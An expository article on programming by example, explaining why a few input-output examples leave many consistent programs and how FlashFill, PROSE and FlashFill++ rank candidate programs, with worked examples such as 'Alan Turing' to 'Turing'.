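# Why examples do not determine a program, and how readable programs can generalize wrongly

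## Learning a program from examples, and why the examples do not settle which program

Programming by example is a way to get a computer program without writing it. A person supplies a few inputs and the output they want for each, and a system searches for a program that turns every one of those inputs into its output. The technique belongs to program synthesis, the branch of computer science that studies how to generate programs automatically from a statement of what they should do. Traditionally, that statement is a complete logical specification. *Programming by Examples*, by Gulwani and Jain, illustrates this with a sorting routine, whose specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input in which no element is larger than the one after it. This specifies the result for every possible input, which a few examples cannot do. People use examples anyway because almost anyone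 can write one. Gulwani and Jain estimate that 99% of computer users cannot program, and these users would find writing a logical specification even harder.

Most systems limit their search to programs written in a small programming language, called a *domain-specific language*. A language for spreadsheet text might have operators that cut out part of a string, join strings, and insert fixed text, and little else. Its designer wants it rich enough to contain the programs people need but small enough to search quickly.

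A program in the language is *consistent* if it gives the required output on every example the user supplies. It is *intended* if it also gives the output the user wants on the inputs they have not shown. Finding any consistent program is not enough, because the user needs the intended one or another that behaves the same way. *Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), treats this as a challenge peculiar to programming by example.

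### From LISP functions to Excel

The first systems appeared in the 1970s and wrote programs in LISP, a language built around lists that was then standard in artificial intelligence research. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described GAP, a system that took a single input with its output and inferred the function the user "obviously" intended (the quotation marks are Hardy's). One such pair does not determine the function, so GAP relied on built-in knowledge of LISP programming to guess it. Shaw et al. (1975), in *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples*, also worked from a single pair and relied on heuristics.

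Summers (1977) made the idea more systematic in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*. For each example, his system, THESYS, first worked out a specific computation that would produce the output. It then derived the conditions that decide which computation applies, and expressed the computations and conditions as recurrence relations, which define a result in terms of the result for a smaller input. From these relations it could write a recursive program that handles lists longer than any in the examples.

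In a related approach, programming by demonstration, a system learns a program from a person's demonstration of a task. *Version Space Algebra and Its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (Lau, Domingos and Weld, 2000) applies this approach to repetitive text editing, and a longer article, *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001), describes the resulting system, SMARTedit. To number a long shopping list, a user numbers one item, and SMARTedit learns a procedure for the rest. The users studied did not want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds of a task, so the system had to generalize from very few examples. Even small actions are ambiguous. When the cursor moves from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6, the user may have meant "move to the next line" or "move to the beginning of line 6". When someone opens a file they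 have just created, the action might be "open the file named expenses.doc" or "open the most recently created file".

Lau and colleagues handled this by keeping all the candidates. They borrowed the idea of a *version space* from the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell. For a language H and a set of examples D, the version space is the set of all consistent programs:

VS(H, D) = { h in H : h(i) = o for every example (i, o) in D }

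Each new example can remove programs from the set of candidates but never add any. SMARTedit runs all the remaining programs on a new input and collects the distinct outputs.

Programming by example reached a mass audience through Microsoft Excel. Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* traces the feature to a flight in December 2009, when a passenger asked Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher, how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names. Gulwani didn't know, and went to look at what Excel users were asking for help with. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) reported that people on the help forums mostly described the program they needed with examples of input and output. The examples often left the task underspecified, so the user and the expert exchanged messages, sometimes for days. Gulwani intended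 his system to replace the expert. Microsoft shipped the feature in Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. The user types the desired result beside the first row, and Excel offers to fill in the rest of the column.

In the same account, Gulwani illustrates the difficulty with a user who turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R". The R could be the initial of Rick or of Rashid. Both readings fit this example, but they produce different outputs for almost any other name.

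### Five programs for one example

Suppose a user has a column of names and types "Turing" beside "Alan Turing". Many programs in Gulwani's string language are consistent with this one example. Here are five short ones, with what each returns on two other names.

| Program | Notation | "Grace Hopper" | "Ada King Lovelace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last word | SubStr2(v, AlphTok, −1) | "Hopper" | "Lovelace" |
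| The second word | SubStr2(v, AlphTok, 2) | "Hopper" | "King" |
| The text after the first space | SubStr(v, Pos(SpaceTok, ε, 1), CPos(−1)) | "Hopper" | "King Lovelace" |
| Characters 6 to the end | SubStr(v, CPos(5), CPos(−1)) | " Hopper" | "ing Lovelace" |
| The constant "Turing" | ConstStr("Turing") | "Turing" | "Turing" |

Here v is the input string and AlphTok matches a run of letters, so SubStr2(v, AlphTok, 2) is the second run of letters in the input. A negative number in place of the 2 counts from the right. SubStr cuts out the text between two positions. CPos gives a position by counting characters from zero, so CPos(5) is just before the sixth character, and CPos(−1) is the end of the string. Pos finds a position by what surrounds it, in this case a space on the left and anything (the empty pattern ε) on the right.

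How much a second example narrows the choice depends on the example. If the user adds "Grace Hopper" to "Hopper", the constant program no longer fits. Neither does "characters 6 to the end", which now returns an extra leading space because "Grace" is one letter longer than "Alan". If the user had added "Emmy Noether" to "Noether" instead, that program would still fit, since "Emmy" and "Alan" have the same length.

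That leaves "the last word", "the second word" and "the text after the first space". All three give the same result on every ordinary two-word name. On "Ada King Lovelace" they give "Lovelace", "King" and "King Lovelace" respectively, and nothing in the two examples favours one answer over another.

Most readers will feel that "Lovelace" is right because they know what surnames are and who she was. But she was Ada King by marriage and Countess of Lovelace by title, so somebody compiling family names might well want "King". If the column also contains "Vincent van Gogh", and the user wants "Lovelace" from one row and "van Gogh" from the other, none of the three surviving programs works. "The last word" returns "Gogh", "the second word" returns "van", and "the text after the first space" gets van Gogh right but Lovelace wrong. If the user supplied both rows as examples, the search would need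 a longer program, probably one with a conditional. A version space can therefore contain many programs that fit the examples so far but no short program that does what the user wants, and this may only become clear after one or two more examples.

### When a surplus of programs does harm

Having many programs that fit the examples is not a problem if they all behave the same on every input. Kudasov (2026), in *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization*, uses a small arithmetic language whose expressions contain only the variable x, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication. The expressions x·x and x·(x·1) both fit the examples 2 ↦ 4, 3 ↦ 9 and 4 ↦ 16, as do endless further variations. It makes no difference which of the two the system returns, because they give the same result for every x.

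In this language the examples in fact leave no other kind, as a short calculation confirms. Every expression in it is a polynomial whose coefficients are whole numbers, none of them negative. The example 2 ↦ 4 allows four such polynomials: 4, x + 2, 2x and x². At x = 3 their values are 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the example 3 ↦ 9 leaves x² alone. But add subtraction to the language, and

x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

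fits all three examples too, since the extra term vanishes at 2, 3 and 4. At x = 5 it gives 31, where x² gives 25. This is the harmful kind of multiplicity: programs that agree on the examples and behave differently on inputs nobody has shown. The examples are the same as before. Only the language has grown.

Synthesis systems that build large expressions out of small ones commonly save work by keeping only one expression for each distinct behaviour. Up to depth 3, Kudasov counts several thousand expressions in the arithmetic language but only a few dozen behaviours. However, these systems compare outputs only on the example inputs, so they can also discard programs that behave differently on other inputs. With "Alan Turing" as the sole example, all five programs in the table output "Turing", so such a system would keep whichever it built first and discard the other four, just as it discards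 x·(x·1). According to Kudasov, the system usually returns the first program it finds, and the user adds examples if that program is wrong.

Whether a difference in behaviour causes harm also depends on which inputs occur. Gulwani recounts a forum thread in which a user wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from messy rows of text. The expert first suggested taking the twelve characters after the first "]", which failed on a row with no bracket. The expert's second program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right. It failed on a row where the name GEDA-MARY appeared before the number. The third program looked for any three characters, a hyphen, any three characters, a hyphen and any four characters. It worked on the whole spreadsheet, and the user closed the thread.

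Gulwani points out that the expert could just as well have required digits in those positions, or even required the first three characters to be 865. These three programs may well return identical results on every row the user had. The choice among them was harmless for that spreadsheet, but it would matter as soon as a row had a number beginning with 212. With the thread closed, the user would have no particular reason to check.

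### Why fitting the data is not enough

Even a cleverer system cannot avoid the problem by relying on the examples alone. Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) showed that a learner with no preference beyond fitting the data cannot classify any new case.

If a learner must label each of N possible inputs yes or no, and rules out no function in advance, it starts with 2^N possible labellings. Once it has seen the labels of n inputs, 2^(N−n) labellings still fit. For any unseen input, each remaining labelling that assigns yes can be paired with one that assigns no and is otherwise identical. Both fit the examples, because the input is not among them. Exactly half of the remaining labellings therefore assign yes, so a vote among them is a tie, however many other examples the learner collects. If there are k possible outputs instead of two, each gets an equal share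 of the vote.

The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* makes the same point by counting bits. A function of m yes-or-no features amounts to a table of 2^m bits. A training set of n distinct cases fixes n of those bits and leaves the others free, so the learner has only memorized its data. To generalize, it needs a bias, which is a reason other than the data to favour certain functions. The section adds that learning is possible because, in the real world, some functions are more likely than others.

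In programming by example, some of the bias comes from the language. Lau and colleagues use "bias" to mean the restriction on which functions are candidates, so a smaller set of candidates is a stronger bias. The arithmetic example showed that restricting the language can achieve a lot, but it is seldom enough. Gulwani's string language has conditionals that can test how many words the input contains. It therefore includes a program that returns the last word of any name with fewer than three words and returns "banana" for all others. That program is consistent with both the Turing and the Hopper examples. Nobody would want it, and a system that prefers shorter programs would pass it over, but the examples do not rule it out. The system therefore needs a second source of bias, an order of preference among the programs that the language allows. Mitchell's argument proves that some such preference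 is necessary, but it does not show how to choose a good one, and a bad preference will still select a program that fits the examples.

### The appeal of programs that people can read

Any learner faces this problem, including a neural network. But Gulwani and Jain observe that programming by example produces programs a person can read and even edit, whereas much of machine learning produces black boxes. According to Gulwani and colleagues, the result is more interpretable when the user supplies a grammar, a skeleton of the allowed programs, because the system derives the result from that skeleton. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis methods, goes further and argues that people can inspect the structure of models represented as programs, debug their logic and in many cases formally verify their behaviour.

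Those properties appeal to people worried about what a powerful AI system might do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "verifiable program synthesis" among the routes to systems that are safe by design. The proposal is to distil part of what a machine learning system has learned into formally verified code, which could then serve as one module of a larger system. The document says that only some knowledge can be converted this way. A physicist could usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

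Hybrid designs try to keep both kinds of knowledge. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) describes languages that mix readable operators, such as if-then-else, with neural components. A reader can follow the branching in such a program without knowing what the network inside a condition responds to. To fix this, researchers have tried restricting the language to readable operators, which makes the design similar to Gulwani's again.

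Verification needs a specification. The sorting routine has one, and a proof that the code meets it is very useful. In programming by example, the user supplies only examples, and all five programs in the table provably satisfy "Alan Turing" ↦ "Turing". Nothing more can be verified unless somebody writes down what should happen on the other inputs, which is the work the user was trying to avoid.

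Reading a program is a different sort of check, because readers can compare the program with what they have in mind. Each of the five programs is one line long, and a patient reader could understand any of them. But someone looking at a column of two-word names could understand "the second word" perfectly and accept it even if it is the wrong program.

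## How FlashFill-style systems rank the programs that fit

Before Flash Fill can complete a column, it has to pick one program from the version space. It scores the consistent programs with a *ranking function* and runs the top-ranked one. According to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017), Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example. Flash Fill therefore had to rely mainly on ranking to find the right program.

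### Storing more programs than a computer could list

In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) say that often more than 10^20 programs fit the examples. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Ellis and Gulwani cite the 2015 paper for a figure on the order of 10^100, although the number in that paper is 10^20. With either number, there are too many programs for the system to list or score one at a time.

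*Version space algebra*, which came from Lau and colleagues' work on SMARTedit, avoids this problem. The system stores sets of interchangeable program parts and the ways they combine, rather than whole programs.

The operator SubStr needs a left and a right position. If 100 expressions give the correct left position in the example and another 100 give the correct right position, any left expression works with any right one, because all the left expressions give the same position on this example, as do all the right ones. That makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 programs, which the system stores as two lists with 200 entries in total. For an operator with three arguments, whose sets of expressions are E1, E2 and E3, the number of programs is |E1| × |E2| × |E3|, but the storage grows only as |E1| + |E2| + |E3|.

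Programs that join strings need a different structure, because the same output can be cut into pieces in many ways. The system builds a graph with one node before the first character of the output, one in each gap between characters, and one after the last. An edge from one node to a later one holds all the expressions that produce the characters between them. Each path from the first node to the last is one way of cutting the output into pieces, and choosing one expression on each edge of the path gives a complete program.

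Singh and Gulwani illustrate this with a user who has a column of first names (Roger, Simon, Benjamin, John) and wants "Mr." in front of each. The user types "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger". The output has nine characters, so the graph has ten nodes and 45 edges, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to cut the output into pieces. The "M" has to be a constant, because there is no M in "Roger". The "r" of "Mr." could also be a constant, but the system can get it from the input, using the capital R at the start or the r at the end. It finds over 1,000 expressions that extract this letter and over 10,000 that extract "Roger". Any expression for the letter can be combined with any expression for the name, so a single example yields over 10 million programs from about 11,000 stored expressions.

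The number of programs that fit an example grows exponentially with the length of the output. Suppose that every stretch of an n-character output had m expressions. Each of the n − 1 gaps between characters is either cut, which adds a piece and multiplies the count by m, or left uncut, which leaves the count unchanged. The total is therefore m(1 + m)^(n−1). With m = 1,000 and a 34-character output, this is more than 10^100 programs, on a graph with 595 edges and 595,000 expressions. Real tasks have fewer programs, because many stretches of the output do not occur in the input and can only be constants, but an output as long as an ordinary address can still have an enormous number.

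### Mr. Roger and M.Sipser

Every program that copies the "r" of "Mr." from the input is wrong. For example, one that copies the first letter in lower case gives "Ms. Simon", "Mb. Benjamin" and "Mj. John". "Ms. Simon" would look plausible in a spreadsheet.

Treating single letters as constants fixes this error but causes another. Another of Singh and Gulwani's users wants to shorten the first name in each full name to an initial, so that "Mark Sipser" becomes "M.Sipser". If the "M" is a constant, the next row, Louis Johnson, becomes "M.Johnson". Copying from the input whenever possible gets Louis Johnson right but brings back the "Ms. Simon" error.

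Length does not distinguish the two cases, since the "r" is one character out of nine and the "M" is one out of eight. Singh and Gulwani suggest other clues. The "r" sits between two constants, "M" and ".", which makes it more likely to be a constant too. The "M" of "M.Sipser" is a capital letter that can be copied from the input without a change of case, and programs that extract the first capital letter are common in practice. No single clue is conclusive. The "r" at the end of "Roger", for instance, can also be copied without a change of case.

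The same problem arises within a single extraction. A user with addresses types "Cambridge" beside "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". The system finds over a million expressions that fit, among them "the third run of letters" and "the text between the first and second commas". On "512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911", the first gives "Los" and the second gives "Los Angeles". Both can be explained in a few words. Singh and Gulwani point out that the correct expression picks out text with a comma at each end, whereas the wrong one relies on counting to the third run. That is a useful hint for spreadsheets, but it would be hard to derive from a general preference for simpler programs.

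### Learning the weights from solved tasks

If many weak clues bear on the choice, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Singh and Gulwani learned the weights from tasks for which they had several examples. Their score is linear:

f(x) = w0 + w1·g1 + w2·g2 + … + wm·gm

The g's are numerical features of a program, such as the length of an extracted piece relative to the output, whether its neighbours are constants, and how often its pattern occurs. The w's are the weights the system must learn.

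Training requires labeled programs, and the system can use version spaces to label them without anyone reading a program. For each training task, it computes the version space of every example separately and then intersects them. It labels the programs in the intersection correct, because they fit all the examples, and labels programs that fit only some of the examples wrong. If a second example that maps "Simon" to "Mr. Simon" is added to the earlier one, the program that outputs "Ms. Simon" is no longer in the intersection and is labeled wrong.

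This assumes that a task has enough examples that only correct programs fit them all. Singh and Gulwani state this assumption, and they used five examples per task. Five examples rule out most of the candidates that matter in practice, but the training data can still label a program correct when it fits all five and would fail on a sixth.

The next choice was what the training should reward. Search engines learn to rank too, and their usual goal is to put all relevant documents above the irrelevant ones, or the most relevant document first. Singh and Gulwani needed less. If any correct program comes top, the user gets the right column, and it does not matter if a thousand other correct programs are at the bottom. Their loss function therefore compares only the best wrong program with the best correct one:

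L = Σ sign( max f(wrong programs) − max f(correct programs) )

The loss is a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes +1 if a wrong program scores highest and −1 if a correct one does. Suppose the correct programs for an example score 5 and −40, and the wrong ones score 4.9 and 4.8. The loss for that example is −1, the best possible, even though both wrong programs score higher than the second correct one.

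Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights in small steps, cannot use this function directly because it jumps between −1 and +1 with nothing in between. Singh and Gulwani replaced it with a smooth version:

L ≈ Σ tanh( c1 · [ (1/c2) log Σ_wrong e^(c2·f) − (1/c2) log Σ_correct e^(c2·f) ] )

The expression (1/c2) log Σ e^(c2·f) approximates the maximum, because the exponential makes the largest score dominate the sum. For scores of 2 and 3, it gives about 3.31 when c2 = 1 and 3.000005 when c2 = 10. The function tanh is a smooth step from −1 to +1, and c1 sets how steep the step is. Gradient descent on the resulting function can still get stuck in poor solutions, so Singh and Gulwani restarted it 1,000 times from random weights and kept the weights that did best on the training tasks.

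Because the loss uses tanh, which is nearly flat away from the middle, an example that the current weights get badly wrong has almost no effect on how training adjusts them. If a rare kind of task needs weights that would worsen results on a common kind, training is likely to favor the common kind and leave the rare one wrong.

### Finding the best program without scoring them all

Scoring 10^20 programs one by one would take too long, so Singh and Gulwani learned a separate ranking for each level of the structure that stores them. The system ranks pairs of positions, then the alternatives on each edge of the graph, then the paths. It ranks paths from left to right, keeping only the best path to each node.

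This shortcut works only if the score of a path builds up edge by edge, so the features for whole paths are things like the number of pieces and the sum, product, maximum and minimum of the edge weights. This excludes two kinds of information that turned out to be useful. One is whether two of the pieces come from overlapping parts of the input. That depends on two edges at once, and the route planner would already have discarded one of the candidates before it could check. The other is what a complete program would do to the other rows, which can't be computed until the path is finished.

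### What the learned ranking achieved

Singh and Gulwani tested the method on 175 string tasks from the Excel product team and help forums. They compared it with Flash Fill's earlier hand-written ranking, which followed Occam's razor by putting the smallest and simplest program first. This ranking favored programs with fewer pieces, simpler patterns, and positions defined by patterns rather than by counting characters.

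With the old ranking, the system needed an average of 4.17 examples to learn a task. With the learned ranking, trained on 30% of the tasks, it needed 1.48. (The paper's table lists 1.49 for the same split.) Training on 20% or 40% of the tasks hardly changed the result. On one random split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking found the right program from one example for 91 tasks, and the old ranking for none. With up to two examples, the learned ranking succeeded on 110 tasks and the old ranking on 18.

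The average for the old ranking probably understates how many examples it needs. In 72 of the 123 tasks it needed all five available examples, which Singh and Gulwani count as a failure to learn the task, so those tasks could require more than five. The learned ranking had four such failures. It added about 20 milliseconds of computation per task on average, too little for users to notice.

Choosing the smallest program scored 0 out of 123, but this is limited evidence against Occam's razor, because "smallest" here means smallest in Gulwani's string language under one particular set of tie-breaking rules. A different language would make different programs short. The experiment does show that this notion of simplicity was a poor guide to what Excel users wanted, and that a few dozen tasks contained enough information to do far better.

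### "Do. Oliver"

The mistake illustrated by the "Mr. Roger" example still occurred two years later. Ellis and Gulwani describe a spreadsheet of professors' names in which the user types "Dr. Rebecca" beside "Rebecca". The resulting program took the "r" of "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca", so it turned the next row, "Oliver", into "Do. Oliver".

The system was PROSE, a Microsoft library that grew out of Flash Fill. It searches for programs in a language that a developer supplies. Its ranking preferred programs with fewer constants, because they tend to generalize better, and programs that extract the first character of the input, because that operation is very common. Together, these preferences wrongly favoured extracting the "r". Ellis and Gulwani then tried a ranking that was learned from data and used only the structure of programs, but it made the same error. They argue that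 the text of a program does not contain a strong enough signal.

Ellis and Gulwani used the *execution trace*, the record of what a program does while it runs, to help rank programs. The faulty program extracts the R of "Rebecca" and then all of "Rebecca", so it extracts the R twice. The programs people want usually extract each piece of data only once. Overlapping extractions strongly suggest a wrong program, repeated extractions suggest one less strongly, and adjacent extractions weakly suggest a correct one.

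The overlap feature also handles the earlier pair of names. Copying the "r" of "Mr." from "Roger" overlaps with copying "Roger", but copying the "M" of "Mark" does not overlap with copying "Sipser". Checking for overlap therefore separates two cases that the length of the piece could not. It will sometimes fail, as when a user wants "Rebecca (R)", which needs a program that reads the R twice.

### Checking the rows that the user has not filled in

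The other new source of evidence was the rest of the column. Users normally give one or two outputs but have many more inputs, and the system can run each candidate program on all of them. In one of Ellis and Gulwani's examples, a user turns "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". The simplest program adds a bracket at the end. Further down the column, one entry already has its bracket, and this program turns it into "[CPT-115]]". The new ranking chose a more complicated program that adds a bracket only when one is missing, which makes all the outputs look alike.

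Another column contains bibliographic fragments such as "Missing page numbers, 1993" and "64-67, 1995", and the user wants the year. A program that extracts the first number is shorter than one that looks for years, but it returns 64 from "64-67, 1995". A user probably wouldn't want a list of years with one 64 in it.

To measure this, the system looks for a short description of all the outputs, which Ellis and Gulwani call a *descriptor*. It is one or more patterns such as "[CPT-", then digits, then "]". The comparison is between two hypotheses about a candidate program: either it is correct and all the outputs Y are intended, or it is wrong and only the outputs Y_L that the user typed are intended. If Y_U stands for the remaining outputs, the log of the odds is, up to a constant,

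log P(Y | correct) − log P(Y_U | incorrect)

Ellis and Gulwani approximate both probabilities with the same descriptor D. The terms for individual outputs in Y_U then appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

θ·φ(D) + Σ log P(y | D), summed over the outputs y in Y_L

The first term measures whether the descriptor looks like those of correct programs, which tend to have few separate patterns and no empty outputs. The vector φ(D) holds features like these, and θ holds their learned weights. The second term measures how typical the user's own examples are under that descriptor. A program scores badly if the outputs the user typed are unusual among the outputs it produces.

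The patterns include some knowledge of the world, because the descriptors can match names, places and dates as well as letters and digits. A user who types "Brenda" beside "Brenda Everroad" probably wants first names throughout. PROSE returned "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie" for a row naming two people, while the new system returned "Cheryl".

But the outputs help only if the rival programs produce different kinds of output. In the "Ada King Lovelace" row from the Turing example, a system of this sort might detect that "King Lovelace" is odd in a column of single surnames. That would not help it choose between "King" and "Lovelace", which are both ordinary names.

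### How much each kind of evidence contributes

Ellis and Gulwani collected 447 string transformation tasks and 488 text extraction tasks, in which the system learns to extract structured tables from log files. For each task, PROSE listed its 1,000 highest-ranked consistent programs, and the new model chose among their outputs. It added the probabilities of all programs that gave the same outputs, so outputs shared by several programs could beat those of a single program with a higher score. The accuracies below, from the submission version of *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, are the percentages of tasks on which every predicted output was right.

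| Evidence | Strings, training | Strings, held out | Extraction, training | Extraction, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 13.7 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| PROSE's own ranking | 76.4 | – | 65.8 | – |
| Execution trace only | 56.6 | 46.1 | – | – |
| Outputs only | 68.2 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 68.2 |
| Program structure only | 77.9 | 57.9 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| All features | 88.4 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 69.2 |

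PROSE has no held-out figure because its developers had tuned its ranking by hand on these same tasks. Its 76.4% is therefore a training score. The combined model beats it by seven points on tasks the model had never seen, which is more impressive than a seven-point gap between two held-out scores would be. For extraction the gap is only 3.4 points, and the held-out figure is uncertain by about two points.

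The row for program structure is the most relevant to how far a preference over program text can go. On the training tasks, program structure does about as well as PROSE, but its score drops by 20 points on new string tasks and by 14 on new extraction tasks. The scores based on outputs barely drop. For extraction, outputs alone do nearly as well on new tasks as everything combined. Ellis and Gulwani attribute this to the number of features, since descriptors have simpler structures than programs and so leave less to overfit. The ranking learned from program text carried over poorly even to new tasks from the same collection.

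These percentages are weaker evidence of an ordinary user's chances than they seem, because the experimenters gave each task more examples until a correct program appeared among PROSE's top 1,000. One example was enough for 91% of the string tasks and all the extraction tasks. The experiment measures how well the model picks from a list that PROSE had already cut down and that, by construction, always contained a correct program.

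The method was also slower. Listing the top 1,000 string programs took almost three seconds on average, compared with under half a second for the top one alone, and computing the descriptors could take another second. Ellis and Gulwani thought a data scientist with a large data set would wait that long. For ordinary spreadsheet users, they proposed making a quick suggestion from a short list of programs while working out a better one in the background, in case the user objected to the first.

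### Putting the operators in order

Later work at Microsoft instead relies on a larger language. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2022) describes a language with over 40 operators, including ones for dates and for rounding numbers. Flash Fill's language had only three that worked directly on strings, and this caused errors that no ranking could prevent. For example, a system with no way to represent months, given "nov" and "November", can learn to add "ember", which turns "jan" into "Janember".

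A bigger language allows better programs but also more bad ones, and it contains many ways of doing the same thing. To get "Olympia" out of "WA, Olympia, UTC-8", a program can split the text at the commas and take the second part, or find the two commas and cut out the text between them. A traditional ranking would score both. FlashFill++ instead has a hand-written rule that splitting comes before cutting, so it explores cutting only if splitting yields no program consistent with the examples. Similar rules put a program that produces the output in one piece before one that joins pieces, and a number taken straight from the input before a rounded one.

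Together, these local preferences define an order on whole programs. Roughly, the system compares the outermost operators of two programs first, and if they are the same it compares their arguments from left to right, so an advantage at the top outweighs anything further down. Cambronero and colleagues give the example of producing "24.00" from a sentence that mentions a price of $24.58. One program extracts "24" and joins ".00" to it. The other reads 24.58 as a number, rounds it down and formats the result. The first is probably a good deal smaller, so a score that adds up the parts would need careful tuning to rank it below the second. The declared order ranks it lower because it uses joining at the top level. The system then uses a conventional score to choose between programs that the order leaves tied.

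FlashFill++ also discards some consistent programs before ranking. Infinitely many numbers round to 24, so the system cannot try them all when it works backwards from "24.00". Its designers therefore added a rule, called a *cut*, that limits the search to complete numbers in the sentence. This leaves 24.58 and 46, the number of units available. The rule excludes programs that extract "24.5" from "24.58" and round it, which the designers were happy to lose. Like ranking, a cut is a form of bias, but it is harsher because it removes programs that could still have won with a low rank if the others failed.

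The strict order can go wrong too. Suppose a user wants to round prices to whole dollars, and the price in the first row is $24.00. Copying the number fits, so the system does not try rounding until the user supplies a row with cents.

On three public benchmark sets with 886 tasks, FlashFill++ solved 819, while the researchers' reimplementation of Flash Fill solved 575. About three quarters of the gain came from the PROSE set, where FlashFill++ solved 353 of 354 tasks and Flash Fill solved 172. A task counted as solved if the system reached a correct program within a 20-second time limit, after the experimenters had given it as many failing rows as it needed. FlashFill++ needed an average of 1.46 to 1.69 examples per solved task, depending on the set. Flash Fill needed 1.26 to 1.54, but it solved fewer and presumably easier tasks.

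To isolate the effect of the declared order, Cambronero and colleagues ran FlashFill++ without it. The average number of examples rose from 1.53 to 1.59, and the average time from 229 to 361 milliseconds. So the order made the search much faster and the choice of program very slightly better. Most of the 244 additional tasks must have come from having operators for dates and numbers. The designers also report that a good conventional ranking takes many developer-months, and that theirs took far less because the order already determined most of the ranking.

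### Two programs for David Walker

FlashFill++ uses a larger language partly so that it can generate code people can read. The main example in *FlashFill++* combines the name "David Walker" and the number "623179" into "D-6231#walker". Flash Fill's Python program for this is full of convoluted pattern matching. The FlashFill++ program has one short line for each piece, and a language model then gives the variables helpful names. Most people surveyed for the paper found the FlashFill++ code more readable, and adding the names improved it further.

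The two programs also do different things. Flash Fill's program takes the last word of the name, the first run of capital letters, and all but the last two digits of the number. FlashFill++'s program takes the second word, the first character, and the first four digits. Given the name "JD Salinger" and a seven-digit number, they produce different initials and different digits. Given "Ada King Lovelace", Flash Fill's program writes "lovelace" and FlashFill++'s writes "king".

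Both programs fit the example, but in the most readable version the language model named the variable that holds the second word `last_name`. That name is correct for David Walker, but for Ada King Lovelace the program would store "king" in `last_name`, and someone reading the code would probably assume the variable held her last name.

### What the ranking encodes

All these systems take their preferences from people's experience with other tasks. Singh and Gulwani's weights come from the problems that the Excel team and forum users supplied. PROSE's developers adjusted its ranking until it did well on their collection, and the designers of FlashFill++ wrote down rules of thumb that programmers use. A ranking built in any of these ways summarizes what people usually mean when they give an example like this one.

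Even a very good summary can be wrong about a particular user. Suppose two people have the same column of dates, none later than the twelfth of the month, and each types "March" beside "3/3/2020". One writes the day first and the other writes the month first. For "2/3/2020" in the next row, the first wants "March" and the second wants "February". The ranking function receives the same example and column from both, so it returns the same program to both, and one of them gets the wrong months. More training data could show which habit is more common, but the two requests would still be identical. The computer's regional settings might distinguish them, but that information comes from outside the example.

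In Singh and Gulwani's test, one example was not enough for 32 of the 123 tasks, and the system gave no indication that its programs for those tasks were less reliable than those for the other 91. Such errors also affect some users more than others, which average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show. Someone who regularly needs outputs like "Rebecca (R)" will run into the penalty on overlapping extractions every time, even if the ranking works well for everyone else. A language model can draw on a much wider record of what people tend to want, but those are still other people. To find out what this user meant, a system needs evidence from that user, such as another example, an answer to a question, or the reason they chose to fill in a particular row first.

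## Preferring the shortest program, and what that guarantees

A learned ranking must be trained on solved tasks, and it reflects the habits of the people who set them. Occam's razor, the preference for the shortest consistent program, needs no such training. It failed badly in Singh and Gulwani's test, but it is supported by a theorem, which a ranking tuned to Excel users seems to lack.

### Counting bits

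*Minimum description length*, a principle that Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, measures length in bits. It selects the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D given H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write H in a fixed code. L(D given H) is the number of bits needed to write the data for a reader who already has H. In programming by example, the reader also has the inputs, so only the outputs need to be written. A consistent program produces all of them, so L(D given H) is zero and only L(H), the length of the program, remains.

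In the earlier example, "Alan Turing" ↦ "Turing", the six-letter surname takes 30 bits to store, because five bits are enough to tell 32 symbols apart. Suppose that "the last word" takes 40 bits in some language. (The 40 is made up, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) With only this example, the constant "Turing" is shorter than the rule, so the principle selects the constant, and every row in the column becomes "Turing". With a second example, "Grace Hopper" ↦ "Hopper", storing both outputs takes 60 bits and the rule still takes 40, so the rule is shorter by 20. Each further six-letter surname adds 30 bits to the stored outputs and nothing to the rule.

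This leaves out the test that a program storing two outputs needs to decide which one to return. Counting the bits in that test would only increase the rule's advantage at two examples. With one example, no test is needed, so the constant is still shorter.

A user who types "Turing" beside "Alan Turing" doesn't want "Turing" on every row. A designer can get the right answer from that one example by penalizing constants more heavily, as PROSE's ranking in effect did. But the reason for the heavier penalty comes from knowledge about spreadsheets, not from counting bits.

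The second example also leaves open whether the program should return the last word or the second word. These two programs are the same expression except that one contains −1 and the other contains 2, so which is shorter depends on how the code writes whole numbers. The program with −1 is shorter if the code gives its shortest codewords to numbers of small magnitude, and the program with 2 is shorter if the code reserves them for positive numbers. The choice of code would therefore determine whether the shorter program returns "Lovelace" or "King" for "Ada King Lovelace".

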